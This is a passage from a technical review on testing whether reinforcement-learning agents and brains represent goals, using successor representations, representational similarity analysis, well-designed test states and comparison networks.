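*Memory and Planning in Brains and Machines* (Momennejad, 2024) gives the values as *V* = *MR*, where *M* is the successor representation and *R* lists the reward in each state. The values don't show the destination because the multiplication sums over states. From A1 the agent expects 0.729 discounted visits to the end of arm A and none to the end of arm B, and from B1 it expects the opposite. With a reward of 1 at each end, A1 and B1 both have a value of 0.729, but the successor representation still lists the expected visits to each end separately.

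An investigator can estimate *T* for a trained agent by running the agent and counting its moves. *Experience-dependent emergence of multi-scale spatial organization during foraging in freely moving marmosets* estimates *T* this way from the animals' rounds of eight food dispensers, and repeats the analysis for successive blocks of sessions because *T* changes when an animal learns a new route.

There are two ways to get the corridor's *T* wrong. If it lists only places and ignores the cue, position 3 leads to each arm half the time, and A1 and B1 get identical predictions. If instead *M* has separate columns for the A and B states at each position, those states differ at every step by definition, even for an agent with no particular destination, so the investigator has assumed the distinction the test was meant to find.

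The way out is to let *T* depend on the cue but to describe each visited state only by observable features. Five are enough: position 1, position 2, position 3, the end of arm A and the end of arm B. Since the episode ends on arrival, the agent counts one visit to an arm end and nothing afterwards. The discounted expectations are then

| State | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | End of A | End of B |
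|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | γ | γ² | γ³ | 0 |
| B1 | 1 | γ | γ² | 0 | γ³ |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | γ | 0 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | γ |

### Horizon as a distance

A1 and B1 agree on the first three features and differ by γ³ on each of the last two. The straight-line distance between them is √(γ⁶ + γ⁶) = √2·γ³. At position 3 the same calculation gives √2·γ. The difference between the two destinations therefore grows as the agent approaches the turn, and how steeply it grows depends on γ:

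| Discount factor | A1–B1 | A2–B2 | A3–B3 | First distance ÷ last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.27 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.25 |

The ratio in the last column is γ². An investigator who measured 0.64 could infer a discount factor of 0.8, or a horizon of about five steps. The distance between A and B at the first position shrinks quickly as the corridor gets longer. With γ at 0.9 and 60 positions before the arms, it would be 0.2% of the distance at the last position, far too small to detect in a noisy recording.

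The horizon also changes which matrix the successor matrix resembles. At γ = 0.9 it correlates at 0.59 with the goal matrix and 0.33 with the position matrix. At γ = 0.5 the correlations are −0.31 and 0.92. A network with a short-horizon successor representation would therefore look like one that encodes position, even though it was making predictions. *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior* describes the same effect for people learning the layout of a museum, where moderately high discount factors reveal the wings of the building and lower ones reveal the individual rooms.

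Since nobody knows a network's discount factor, γ, in advance, it makes sense to try several. *Event Memory and Narrative Dynamics* (2026) compared distances between groups of states with distances between their full successor profiles at γ = 0.9, then checked 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95. The analysis used the full profiles because reducing them to two dimensions kept only 36.1% of their variance.

All of these figures assume that the network's activity copies the successor features, apart from a rotation, a shift or a change of overall scale. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee this. The discount factor sets how much distant rewards count in training, but it does not force the activity to shrink by the same factor at each step. The network also may not weight all five features equally. If it devotes most of its units to the view, the whole matrix will look more like the position matrix. The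 ratio would still be γ² if the network gave the arm ends the same weight at every position, because the A and B states at one position share the same view.

The distance would also grow towards the turn, just as clearly, if the network predicted its own coming turn, left or right, instead of the arm. If the network only remembered the cue, the distance would stay constant, as if γ were 1, so a ratio near 1 could mean either a very long horizon or no prediction. If the memory faded, the distance would shrink as the agent walked.

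Discounting need not be smooth. In *The brain hierarchically represents the past and future during multistep anticipation*, people anticipated a series of environments along a path. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, represented nearby environments but suppressed the patterns for more distant ones below the level for unrelated environments. No single γ produces this suppression, because a discounted visit can be very small but never negative.

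### Estimating horizons in brains

Neuroscientists have used RSA to estimate how far ahead a brain region predicts. Brunec and Momennejad, in *Predictive Representations in Hippocampal and Prefrontal Hierarchies*, analysed brain scans of people navigating long routes in virtual reality. They tested how closely the activity at each point on a route resembled a weighted sum of the activity at later points, using several rates of decline for the weights.

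According to Momennejad's summary, the shortest horizons, about 25 metres, were at the back of the hippocampus. The front of the hippocampus and the orbitofrontal cortex had horizons of 100 to 300 metres, and the front of the prefrontal cortex reached up to a kilometre. The longest prefrontal horizon appeared only when people navigated from memory to a known goal, not when they followed an arrow without knowing the destination.

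That contrast is the most relevant part for goals. Scans taken close together in time tend to resemble each other, which could be mistaken for short-range prediction, but this similarity should affect both conditions. However, people following the arrow were also in an unfamiliar part of the city. Knowing the streets, rather than having a goal, might allow the brain to predict a kilometre ahead.

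Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues (2026), in *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, found a long horizon in animals with no assigned destination. They modelled recordings from rats and mice moving around open boxes, using successor features built from the animals' own paths, and chose the γ that gave each cell the best RSA fit. The best γ was about 0.995 for cells in the subiculum, the main output region of the hippocampus, and about 0.9 for cells in the hippocampal area CA1. At 10 samples a second, these values correspond to horizons of about 20 seconds and one second.

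Bennett and colleagues also compared rival models, and the results support the horizon estimate for the subiculum better than the one for CA1. In the subiculum, the model based on real paths reached an RSA correlation of 0.89, against 0.85 for the same model trained on random paths and 0.79 for a model of place cells (cells that fire at particular locations) with no prediction. In CA1 the three models scored 0.85, 0.87 and 0.81, and the first did not differ reliably from either of the others. The one-second horizon is therefore the best setting for CA1 in a model that did not clearly outperform the place-cell model, which has no horizon.

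Even the better-supported 20-second horizon came from habit. Rodents tend to run along walls and pause in corners, so being in one corner predicts being in the next. Ekman, Kusch and colleagues (2023), in *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events in human visual cortex*, looked for successor-like activity after people had watched an arbitrary sequence of four items. People can predict the next item in such a sequence without heading for a destination. A long horizon in an agent's network could come from equally regular behaviour.

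The most useful design for telling prediction and goals apart is one in which the two hypotheses predict greater similarity for different pairs. Crivelli-Decker, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation*, taught people the layouts of two imaginary zoos, each with nine animals arranged in a plus shape. Each trial named a start and a goal at the ends of two arms, and every route passed through five animals. Routes with the same start but different goals shared their first three animals, and routes with the same goal but different starts shared their last three. Because both kinds of pair shared three animals, the amount of overlap could not explain greater similarity in one kind than the other.

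The team simulated a successor representation with *T* set to a random walk and γ to 0.3. The simulation predicted that, while people planned, activity would be more similar between routes with the same start than between routes with the same goal. In the hippocampi of the 23 people analysed, activity was more similar between routes with the same goal (p = 0.03).

The simulation would have failed even if it had used a separate *T* for each destination instead of the *T* of a random walk, which heads for no goal. Seen from the start, two routes from the same start to different goals differ only in their fourth and fifth animals, with weights of γ³ and γ⁴. Two routes from different starts differ in their first two animals, with weights of 1 and γ. With γ at 0.9, the distances are 1.39 and 1.90, so routes with the same start are closer, as they are for any γ below 1.

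Crivelli-Decker and colleagues also checked whether shared button presses could explain the result. The number of moves two routes shared affected activity in motor cortex but not in the hippocampus. They could not separate the goal from the decision at the centre of the plus, because all routes to one animal in a given zoo required the same move there. They concluded that people recalled that decision ahead of time while navigating.

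## Choosing test states that separate goal, view and action

The design of Crivelli-Decker and colleagues' zoo experiment caused the overlap between the goal and the central move, so more volunteers or a better statistic would not have removed it. Comparing matrices can separate two hypotheses only if some pairs of test states are alike under one hypothesis and different under the other, so the investigator has to include such pairs in the design before recording.

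### Pairs on which the hypotheses disagree

The corridor with two arms already provides some useful pairs of states, and a small change to it adds another. The table gives their predicted dissimilarities, scored 0 or 1 as before.

| Pair of states | Goal | Current view | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and B1: same view and action, different goals | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A1 and A2: same goal and action, different views | 0 | 1 | 0 |
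| A2 and A3: same goal, different views and actions | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A3 with normal buttons and A3 with swapped buttons: same goal and view, different actions | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A network that separates A2 from A3 may encode the view, the action or both. For the last row, the agent learns at the start of the episode which of two buttons will turn it left. At position 3, its view and destination are the same in both cases, but it must press a different button in each.

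These pairs don't rule out one alternative to the goal hypothesis. Arm A is always on the left, so a network that stored "turn left at the end" when it saw the cue would separate A1 from B1 without representing the arm. A second entrance can distinguish the two explanations. If half the episodes start from a corridor on the opposite side of the junction, arm A is on the left for an agent coming from the south and on the right for one coming from the north.

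Suppose the two corridors look different, and the investigator records position 1 for each combination of arm and entrance. The four states make six pairs, and the states in each pair share exactly one property: the arm, the view or the coming turn. Each hypothesis therefore predicts short distances for a different two pairs and long distances for the other four, so any two of the predicted matrices correlate at −0.5.

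Changing the goal partway through an episode adds another test. Suppose the first cue names A and a new cue at position 1 names B. At position 2, the agent's view and next action are the same as in any other episode. Its activity there should resemble B2 if it follows the current goal, or A2 if it still reflects the first cue. Restoring the original goal later helps to rule out the passage of time as the cause of any change in activity, because steady drift would make the first and last periods the least alike. Neither comparison works if the agent ignores the new cue, so the investigator should check that it ends up in arm B.

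### Wall colour and cues

Suppose the walls are red whenever the cue names A and blue whenever it names B. Two states then differ in colour exactly when they differ in goal, so the colour matrix and the goal matrix are identical (r = 1). Any measured matrix will fit both equally well, whatever score the investigator uses. Statistically removing the effect of colour would not help, because it would also remove the effect of the goal.

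The remedy is to record each goal with both colours. Two goals, two colours and three positions make 12 states and 66 pairs, and the correlation between the colour and goal matrices drops to −0.10. Adding only a few exceptions to the rule helps much less. With 20 recordings at position 1, ten for each goal, and the "wrong" colour in one recording per goal, the correlation is still 0.62, and only those two recordings separate colour from goal.

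If the agent trained only with matching colours, the mismatched corridors may confuse it. *Explore-Go* (2024) describes a task in which the background colour goes with the correct action in the training states, and argues that a policy trained only on those states is likely to rely on the colour. Training on more of the states the agent can reach makes this less likely. Mixing the colours during training therefore gives a cleaner test, but it also produces a different agent. For an existing agent, it is worth first testing behaviour in the mismatched corridors. If the cue names A, the walls are blue and the agent goes to B, colour is guiding it.

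The original corridor has a similar fault. Each arm has only one cue, so a network that remembers the cue will produce the same matrix as one that holds the goal. The investigator can fix this by using two cues for each arm, a circle or a star for arm A and a square or a cross for arm B, and recording all four cases at position 1 after the cue has disappeared. If the network remembers the cue, all six distances should be equal. If it encodes the goal, the circle–star and square–cross distances should be short and the other four long. Because the cue-memory matrix is constant, the investigator can skip the correlation and check whether the two distances within a goal are shorter than the other four.

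The prediction of six equal distances assumes that the four cues are equally different from one another. If the circle and star were both red and the other two both green, memory for colour would again look like a goal. It is safer if cues that look alike signal different goals, for example a red circle and a red square.

*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) analyses an experiment of this kind with two monkeys. The monkey had to choose the same target as last time if it saw a vertical grey rectangle or a yellow square, and switch targets if it saw a horizontal grey rectangle or a purple square. The same logic applies here, although the cues indicated a rule rather than a destination.

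Both monkeys were equally accurate, but while the cue was on the screen, activity in the prefrontal cortex grouped the cues mainly by shape in one monkey and by rule in the other. The rule could still be decoded in the first monkey, but a readout trained on some conditions did not work on the rest until after the cue had gone. An investigator who recorded only during the cue would have missed that change. Fascianelli and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on the task and found both patterns among networks that performed equally well, so a result from one trained agent may not hold for another with the same score.

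The two-cue test doesn't separate the goal from the coming turn, because both cues for arm A lead to a left turn. Combining two cues per arm with two entrances fixes this and requires only eight states at position 1.

### Checking a set of states before recording

With more hypotheses, it becomes hard to pick out by eye the states that will separate them. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, developed a way to search for such states. They wanted to know which of six neural networks best predicted how different two faces look to people. The networks shared an architecture but differed in their training tasks or images.

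The procedure treats each network in turn as the true one. It measures how well a second copy of that network, trained from different starting weights, predicts the first copy's dissimilarities, and compares this with the best prediction from any other network. It then adjusts the faces to widen the gap.

Thirty people judged faces optimised this way, thirty judged random faces, and thirty judged faces chosen to cover an even range of differences. On the random and evenly spaced faces, no network predicted people's judgements significantly better than all the others. On the optimised faces, one network did, and it had learned to recover the settings of the 3D face model behind each image. A second optimised set gave the same result. People's judgements of the evenly spaced faces were very consistent, and all six networks came close to the best fit the noise allowed. Anyone who had tested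 only one network on those faces would have seen an excellent score without knowing that the other five also scored well.

Golan and colleagues adjusted the images by following gradients, which requires differentiable networks and a differentiable image generator. For a small maze, a computer can try many sets of states, compute the predicted matrices for each, and keep the set whose most correlated pair of matrices has the lowest correlation. The search should use only the predicted matrices. If it also used the agent's recorded activity, the investigator could choose states because they favoured a particular answer.

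### The agent's own runs or constructed states

States sampled from the agent's own runs show the network working as it normally does. But a competent agent rarely leaves sensible routes to its goal, so its runs may contain few pairs of states with the same view and different goals. View, goal, action and time since the start also tend to be correlated. Constructed states can break these correlations, but they may put the agent in situations it never meets in its own runs.

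In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) divide possible test states into three groups. On-policy states are those the agent encounters when it follows its own policy. Off-policy states are those it could reach by acting differently. Unreachable states are valid under the environment's rules, but the agent cannot reach them from any permitted starting point.

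An investigator can produce off-policy states by making the agent take a few random actions before returning control to it, or by starting it from a point that a human player or another agent has reached. Unreachable states require editing the environment. Witty and colleagues did this in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player earns reward by covering the lines of a grid. When they filled in one line segment in advance, the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude, even though the change if anything left it closer to finishing.

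That agent had trained from one fixed starting position, so it may be an extreme case, but it still shows why constructed states can mislead in both directions. Goal information that is present in the activity during ordinary runs might disappear in a constructed state because the agent is lost. Or two constructed states might produce very different activity that never occurs in ordinary runs and has nothing to do with how the agent finds its way.

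Test states are harder to construct for a recurrent agent because its state includes its memory. An agent placed at position 2 with blank memory has seen no cue and has no reason to prefer either arm. Copying in a memory from another episode may create a combination of memory and view that the network has never had. It is usually better to construct whole episodes by choosing the cue, wall colour and entrance and then letting the agent walk.

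The investigator can then check whether the agent behaves normally in those episodes. Arghal and colleagues did this with their language model by reflecting, rotating and transposing its grid mazes, and by swapping the start and the goal. All four changes preserve the size of the grid, the density of the walls and the length of the shortest route. None of them significantly changed any measure of the model's behaviour, which is some evidence, but not proof, that the model treats the versions identically.

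However, their mazes could not provide a pair like A1 and B1. The model received the entire grid, including the goal, at every step, so two states with different goals never looked the same. Arghal and colleagues chose full visibility partly to keep memory out of the experiment, but a test for a remembered goal needs states where the goal is hidden and the agent has to remember it.

A reasonable compromise is to collect many ordinary episodes, pick out the matched pairs that occur in them, and construct only the missing pairs. If the natural and constructed pairs give different results, the natural pairs are the better guide to what the agent does in ordinary use.

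### The same track on the way to different wells

Two rat experiments from the same laboratory kept the animal's position and running direction the same while its destination changed. In *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals*, Basu, Gebauer and colleagues (2021) used a straight two-metre track with ten water wells. A rat had to alternate between two wells to get water. After at least six correct visits in a row, the water moved to a new pair. Lights under all ten wells signalled the change, so they did not show which wells were the new pair, and the rat found water waiting when it reached them.

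A rat running past the fourth well might therefore be heading for the sixth or the ninth. Some wells also had different partners in different blocks of trials, so the rat reached the same goal from different starting points. This serves much the same purpose as having two cues per goal.

The researchers recorded 68 to 328 neurons at a time in the orbitofrontal cortex, in 18 sessions with four rats. They used a trained readout instead of RSA. The readout began to indicate the next well 1.1 seconds before the rat set off and continued until the rat arrived. Wells along the way scored much lower, so the activity did not simply reflect the rat's position.

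Basu and colleagues tested whether running direction could explain the result by shuffling the goal labels among trials in which the rat ran the same way, then retraining the readout. A readout that relied only on direction would have done as well after the shuffle. They repeated this for speed, acceleration and distance, and also shuffled the labels without restriction. The readout trained on the unshuffled labels beat the best of the five shuffled versions. Each restricted shuffle controls for only one variable, so a combination such as direction and distance could still explain some of the readout's success.

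When a rat went to the wrong well, a readout trained on correct trials identified that well from activity at the start of the trial, as accurately as it identified the right well in correct trials. The activity therefore followed where the rat was going, even when the experimenters were rewarding a different well. An artificial agent's errors are worth keeping because they can likewise separate where the agent is heading from where the reward is.

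The design would suit a recurrent agent that cannot see the distant wells, but only if its memory carries over from one trial to the next. The agent can learn which wells are rewarded only from recent rewards, and a training set-up that clears its memory after each reward would erase that information. The agent also needs to have trained with changing pairs of rewarded wells, or it will keep returning to the old ones.

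Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026), in *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, used the same kind of track with three rewarded wells. The two end wells stayed the same throughout, while the middle well was the same in blocks 1 and 3 but different in block 2. If activity merely drifted over time, it would be least alike in blocks 1 and 3.

The researchers recorded 1,861 neurons in the hippocampal area CA1 of nine rats and compared activity at the same places on the track. Among cells tuned to position, activity patterns were more alike between blocks 1 and 3 (correlation 0.774) than between blocks 1 and 2 (0.614).

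The differences between blocks were also largely independent of the differences between places. Golipour and colleagues looked for directions in the space of possible activity patterns along which activity varied with position or with the block, and found that these were nearly at right angles. A position readout trained on all the blocks together had an average error of 12.6 cm, against 12.7 cm for readouts trained on each block separately. (The separation they measured along the block direction is weaker evidence, because they had chosen that direction to distinguish block 2 from the other two.)

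For RSA, the sizes of these effects matter as much as the angle. The two main position components accounted for 40.1% of the variance in CA1 activity, and the block component accounted for 4.9%. A dissimilarity matrix covering the whole track would therefore mostly resemble the position matrix. The effect of the goal would be easy to overlook in that matrix, but comparing pairs of states matched for position would reveal it.

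The researchers then used light to silence the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus that links the prefrontal cortex to the hippocampus, in four rats. Silencing reduced how accurately a readout of CA1 activity could tell the two arrangements of wells apart, from 72.8% to 65.6% (chance is 50%). It did not significantly change the error in reading out position (10.9 cm without silencing, 11.9 cm with it) or the rats' success rate at the task (89.5% without, 86.5% with). So the CA1 signal that distinguished the arrangements depended partly on the nucleus reuniens, but the rats evidently did not need that signal at full strength to find the wells.

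Golipour and colleagues use "goal state" to mean the arrangement of wells that give reward in a block, not the next destination. Activity in the prefrontal cortex and the nucleus reuniens differed between arrangements but did not predict the next well better than chance.

An artificial agent on this track could be used to test the two meanings directly. After leaving the middle well, the agent heads for the same end well in every block. At the same position on that stretch in blocks 1 and 2, a representation of the next destination should be the same, while a representation of the arrangement should differ. On the way to the middle well, both should differ between the blocks. As in the orbitofrontal experiment, the agent would need a memory that lasts across trials.

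### The same request with different moves

Goals can also stay the same while the required actions change. Crivelli-Decker and colleagues used two zoos with the same nine animals, but the second layout was a mirror image of the first, turned by 90 degrees. A request to go from the zebra to the tiger looked identical in both but required different moves. People made no moves while they planned, so their immediate action was also the same in the two zoos.

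During planning, hippocampal activity was more similar when a request was repeated in the same zoo than when it was repeated in a different zoo (p = 0.006). Activity for routes to the same goal from different starts was also more similar within a zoo than across zoos (p = 0.012). The hippocampus was therefore not representing only the words of the request or the idea of a tiger. Activity in the early visual cortex depended on how the request looked but not on the zoo (p = 0.82).

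These p values are not corrected for multiple comparisons, and neither is the p value of 0.03 for the comparison between routes that shared a goal and routes that shared a start. The overall test of whether the effect of the zoo depended on what the routes had in common gave stronger evidence (p = 0.002).

An artificial agent could take the same test without the goal being confused with the move at the centre. The human participants pressed buttons for fixed directions, so "down" led to the tiger from any arm. An agent that turns relative to its own body would need a different move for each route to the same goal in the southern arm: a right turn from the west, a left turn from the east, and straight on from the north.

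The agent would also need a planning period, in which it sees the request and waits for several steps before it can act. It should learn which zoo it is in before the recording starts, so that its input during recording is the same in both zoos.

In *Learning to Abstract Visuomotor Mappings using Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Velazquez-Vargas, Christian and colleagues (2024) compared two artificial agents that used three keys to move a cursor to a target on a 9-by-9 grid. The directions assigned to the keys switched between two mappings from trial to trial. Both agents used a long short-term memory network and trained across related tasks so that they could adapt as they went along. One agent received an input that identified the current mapping, while the other received only the positions of the cursor and the target.

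The researchers ran each agent for 10,000 episodes. At each square of the grid, they averaged the network's activity separately for the two mappings, then correlated the two averages. The correlations were low in the agent that knew the mapping, with many near zero, and significantly higher in the other agent (p < 0.001). When the researchers grouped the activity by time step instead of by square, the correlation fell to about zero by the sixth step in the agent that knew the mapping but stayed high in the other.

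The same location can produce very different activity when the correct key differs. Velazquez-Vargas and colleagues interpret this as a separate representation for each mapping. A representation of the next key could produce a similar result, because the agent that knows the mapping can choose the right key immediately. The extra input also differs between mappings, which may account for some of the separation.

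The analysis cannot show whether either agent represented its goal, because the averages combined episodes with different targets. Three changes to the set-up could make this testable. First, the investigator would keep the episodes for each target separate. Second, the agents would see the target and the mapping only at the start, so any later trace of them would have to come from memory. Third, the investigator would compare pairs of recordings made at the same square. In some pairs, the target would be the same but the mapping and the next key would differ. In the others, the target would differ but the mapping and the next key would be the same. If a network encoded only the target, its activity would be similar within the same-target pairs and different within the different-target pairs. If it encoded only the next key, the pattern would be reversed.

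## Choosing the networks to compare

Good test states can show that an agent's activity at position 1 differs between trips to arm A and trips to arm B, even when the view and the next action are the same, but not where the difference came from. The architecture might produce it without any training, or it might appear in any network that learned to remember the cue. Comparing the agent with other networks helps separate these explanations if each comparison network lacks one thing that the agent has.

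| Comparison network | What it lacks | What follows if it matches the goal matrix equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained copy | All learning | The architecture and the inputs are enough |
| Supervised or unsupervised network | Reward and control of the body | Learning about the inputs is enough |
| Imitation-trained copy | Reward | Learning to predict the agent's actions is enough |
| Agent with a small discount factor | Training on distant reward | Learning from nearby reward is enough |
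| Agent trained for another goal | This particular goal | The grouping does not depend on the goal |

All the networks should process the same recorded observations in the same order. Otherwise a network that behaves differently will also receive different observations, and its matrix will differ for that reason alone.

### Networks that never learned from reward

An untrained copy has the agent's architecture and random weights. For a language model, the equivalent is the pretrained model before reinforcement learning, which has already learned a great deal. In *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), a language model used tools whose responses depended on a hidden state that changed according to a rule. The prompt did not reveal the rule, and arbitrary symbols replaced the usual labels. The pretrained model's activations already carried part of the hidden state over short horizons. After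 reinforcement learning, a linear readout recovered the state 0.30 to 0.43 above chance, about the same as before. The training had not raised the reward, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning adds nothing. But someone who tested only the final model might have credited the training with information that the pretrained model already carried.

A supervised or unsupervised network shows what a network can learn from the inputs without reward. *A Computational Model of Representation Learning in the Brain Cortex* (2021) trained a model to sort images by colour, shape or size, using different mixes of unsupervised and reinforcement learning. The model reconstructed the images less accurately as the share of reinforcement learning increased (r = 0.68 between that share and the error). The features kept in the reconstructions depended on the sorting rule. A model that sorted by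 colour produced coloured blobs with no clear shape, and one that sorted by shape produced typical shapes with no colour.

Some agents learn from reward and from an extra task at the same time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) gives the example of predicting future observations. That task alone could produce successor-like activity, so such an agent needs to be compared with a copy trained only on the extra task.

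Two networks can get the same RSA score and still represent different things. *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds* (2023) compared networks with recordings from monkey visual cortex. Supervised and unsupervised networks scored about the same under ordinary RSA, but the unsupervised networks were consistently closer to the recordings under measures that took the object categories into account. It is therefore safer to compare networks on the matched pairs of states that separate the hypotheses than on one score for the whole matrix.

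An imitation-trained copy learns to reproduce the agent's actions from recorded episodes. In the corridor with two arms, it has to remember the cue to reproduce the turn at position 3, so it is not a network that only reacts. If it has a recurrent memory, it will probably separate A1 from B1 as the agent does.

Imitation and reinforcement learning can also be more alike than they seem. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) shows that when the only reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each step of a basic policy-gradient algorithm is equivalent to supervised training on the data the model collected while exploring. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a network by supervision on the outputs of a reinforcement-trained one and found the same trade-off in both networks between learning the new task and forgetting an old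 one.

If an agent and its imitator have similar matrices, the imitator may have acquired the goal along with the behaviour. A difference is easier to interpret, because if the imitator behaves like the agent but lacks some structure in its activity, reward probably contributed that structure, perhaps through the critic. An imitator that sees only the current observation is a better model of pure reaction, because it has no memory for storing a destination.

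### A shorter horizon

The comparison networks above do not learn from reward, so a difference between them and the agent could come from any aspect of learning by reward. An agent trained with a small discount factor has the same architecture, algorithm and reward function, but gives less weight to distant rewards. The virtual rodent studies lacked this comparison.

*Short-to-Long* (2026) explains why the discount factor should affect a network's activity as well as its behaviour. In a value network whose layers all learn together, the discount factor sets the targets that train the hidden features.

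The corridor is poorly suited to this comparison. An agent with γ near 0 has no reason to leave position 1, though a small reward for each step forward would fix that. But at position 3 the arm is only one step away, so even the short-horizon agent earns more if it remembers the cue. Training a recurrent network usually passes the error from the turn backward through the earlier steps, so it can shape the memory at position 1 whatever the value of γ, and both agents would then separate A1 from B1.

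A maze with an early choice and a late reward works better. Suppose the agent has to choose an arm immediately and then walk 20 more steps to the reward. At the moment of choice, the reward counts for 0.36 of its full value with γ at 0.95, but only about a millionth with γ at 0.5, so the short-horizon agent has almost no incentive to choose the right arm or keep track of which one the cue indicated. If its activity separates the two destinations as strongly as the long-horizon agent's does, distant reward did not produce the separation.

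The investigator still has to check how the short-horizon agent behaves. In *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022), tasks lasted up to 2,000 steps, yet training with lower discount factors improved final performance on every task. A low discount factor can make learning more stable, and an agent can do well on a long task by collecting near-term rewards.

The long-horizon agent may also have the harder learning problem. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) reports a small simulation in which randomly chosen features represented the values less accurately as γ rose. Some of the difference between two agents could therefore reflect how well each one learned. To reduce this risk, researchers can train agents at several values of γ and compare those that perform about equally well on their own objectives.

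The method in *Short-to-Long* allows a further comparison. It trains separate value networks with different discount factors on shared experience, so an agent can use features that a short-horizon network learned while still pursuing its original long-horizon objective. If such an agent performed well even though those features lacked the supposed goal structure, the structure would not be necessary for long-horizon behaviour, at least at that stage of the network.

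### Another goal in the same maze

The most direct comparison is between agents that have different goals but the same inputs and actions, which the four-cue version of the corridor allows. One agent learns that a circle or a star means arm A and a square or a cross means arm B. A second agent learns that a circle or a square means arm A and a star or a cross means arm B. Both see the same four cues, walk the same corridor and earn the same reward.

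At position 1, after the cue has disappeared, the goal hypothesis predicts short circle–star and square–cross distances in the first agent, and short circle–square and star–cross distances in the second. The two predicted matrices correlate at −0.5. If both agents produce the same matrix, the grouping comes from the cues' appearance or from how the architecture processes them. Each arm still corresponds to one upcoming turn, so the full test also needs the second entrance to separate the two.

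Comparing two agents that each have a single fixed goal is less informative. Moving the reward to another corner of a maze changes the best action and the value in many states, so either of these changes could explain a change in the matrix. The investigator would have to focus on states where both agents make the same move and are the same distance from their rewards.

This comparison and the short-horizon one matter most because they vary which outcome is the claimed goal and how many steps away it is. A network that never learned from reward is less informative because it can differ from the agent for many reasons unrelated to the outcome or its distance.

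### How many copies of each

Two networks that differ only in their random seed can end up with different representations, so one network of each kind is not enough. The starting weights matter too. *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (2022) trained networks that started from language-model weights, image-model weights or random weights on the same kind of recorded reinforcement-learning data. The three kinds remained dissimilar as measured by CKA. Comparison copies should therefore start from the same weights as the agent, or from the same set of random starts.

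Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how much reruns vary in a small language model. They listed the 10,000 strongest pairings of features that were active together, and defined the distance between two models as 1 minus the overlap of their lists. After supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), the models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the original, but fine-tuned models that differed only in their seed were 0.034 to 0.038 from each other. A researcher who compared only one model before training with one model after it would have attributed the whole distance to training.

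The number of reruns limits how much certainty the comparison can provide. Suppose an investigator retrains a network *k* times and every retrained copy lies further from the original than any two copies lie from each other. If the original were no different from another run, each of the *k* + 1 networks would be equally likely to be the odd one out, so the probability of this result would be at most 1/(*k* + 1). Reaching 0.05 therefore takes 19 reruns, however large the effect.

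Comparing two kinds of agent takes fewer networks. Suppose four long-horizon agents all match the goal matrix better than four short-horizon agents do. There are 70 ways to assign eight networks to two groups of four, and in two of them every network in one group matches better than every network in the other, so the probability of such a complete separation by chance is 2/70, or 1/35. With three agents of each kind, it is 2/20, or 1/10. Recording more test states doesn't change these probabilities, because the extra data come from the same networks.

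### Two algorithms in one maze

Agents that pursue the same reward in the same maze can still group the maze's states differently. Halvagal and colleagues compared two training algorithms, using two definitions of when states are equivalent.

The first definition comes from the theory of Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard way to describe a reinforcement-learning task by its states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor. An MDP homomorphism turns a task into a smaller one by merging states and relabelling actions, without changing what leads where or what earns reward. Halvagal and colleagues illustrate it with a grid of four squares:

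| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | Square 3 | Square 4 (goal) |
| **Bottom** | Square 1 | Square 2 |

Reflecting the grid across the diagonal from square 1 to square 4 swaps squares 2 and 3. It also swaps "up" with "right" and "down" with "left". Moving up from square 2 reaches the goal, and the reflected move, right from square 3, reaches it too. In general, if *g* stands for the relabelling of states and actions, it must satisfy

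$$P(s, a, s') = P(g s,\, g a,\, g s') \qquad \text{and} \qquad r(s,a) = r(g s,\, g a)$$

for every state *s*, action *a* and next state *s′*, where *P* is the transition probability and *r* the reward. The reflection passes this test, so squares 2 and 3 can merge and the task shrinks from four states to three. An agent can solve the smaller task and translate the solution back, as *Low-Dimensional State and Action Representation Learning with MDP Homomorphism Metrics* (2021) describes. Halvagal and colleagues call states that merge in this way MDP-symmetric.

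The second definition is policy symmetry, under which two states are equivalent if the agent takes the same action in both. Squares 2 and 3 are not equivalent in this sense, because the agent goes up from square 2 and right from square 3. Both moves are equally good from square 1. If the agent goes up there, squares 1 and 2 are policy-symmetric, even though square 1 is two steps from the goal and square 2 is only one. A network appears to reflect the structure of the task if it groups states by MDP symmetry, and merely to react if it groups them by policy symmetry.

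Halvagal and colleagues then used a simulated version of a labyrinth built for mice, in which six two-way choices lead to a single goal. They trained one network with DQN (deep Q-network), which estimates the value of each action and picks the best, and one with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which adjusts the policy directly with the help of a critic. The networks were identical up to the output layers. Both took an overhead view of the maze as input, received a reward of 1 at the goal and learned to reach it consistently.

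The researchers recorded each network's activity in every state, subtracted the average pattern, and measured the cosine similarity of each pair of patterns (1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles). In the DQN network, MDP-symmetric states had highly similar patterns, while states with the same best action did not. The opposite was true in the PPO network.

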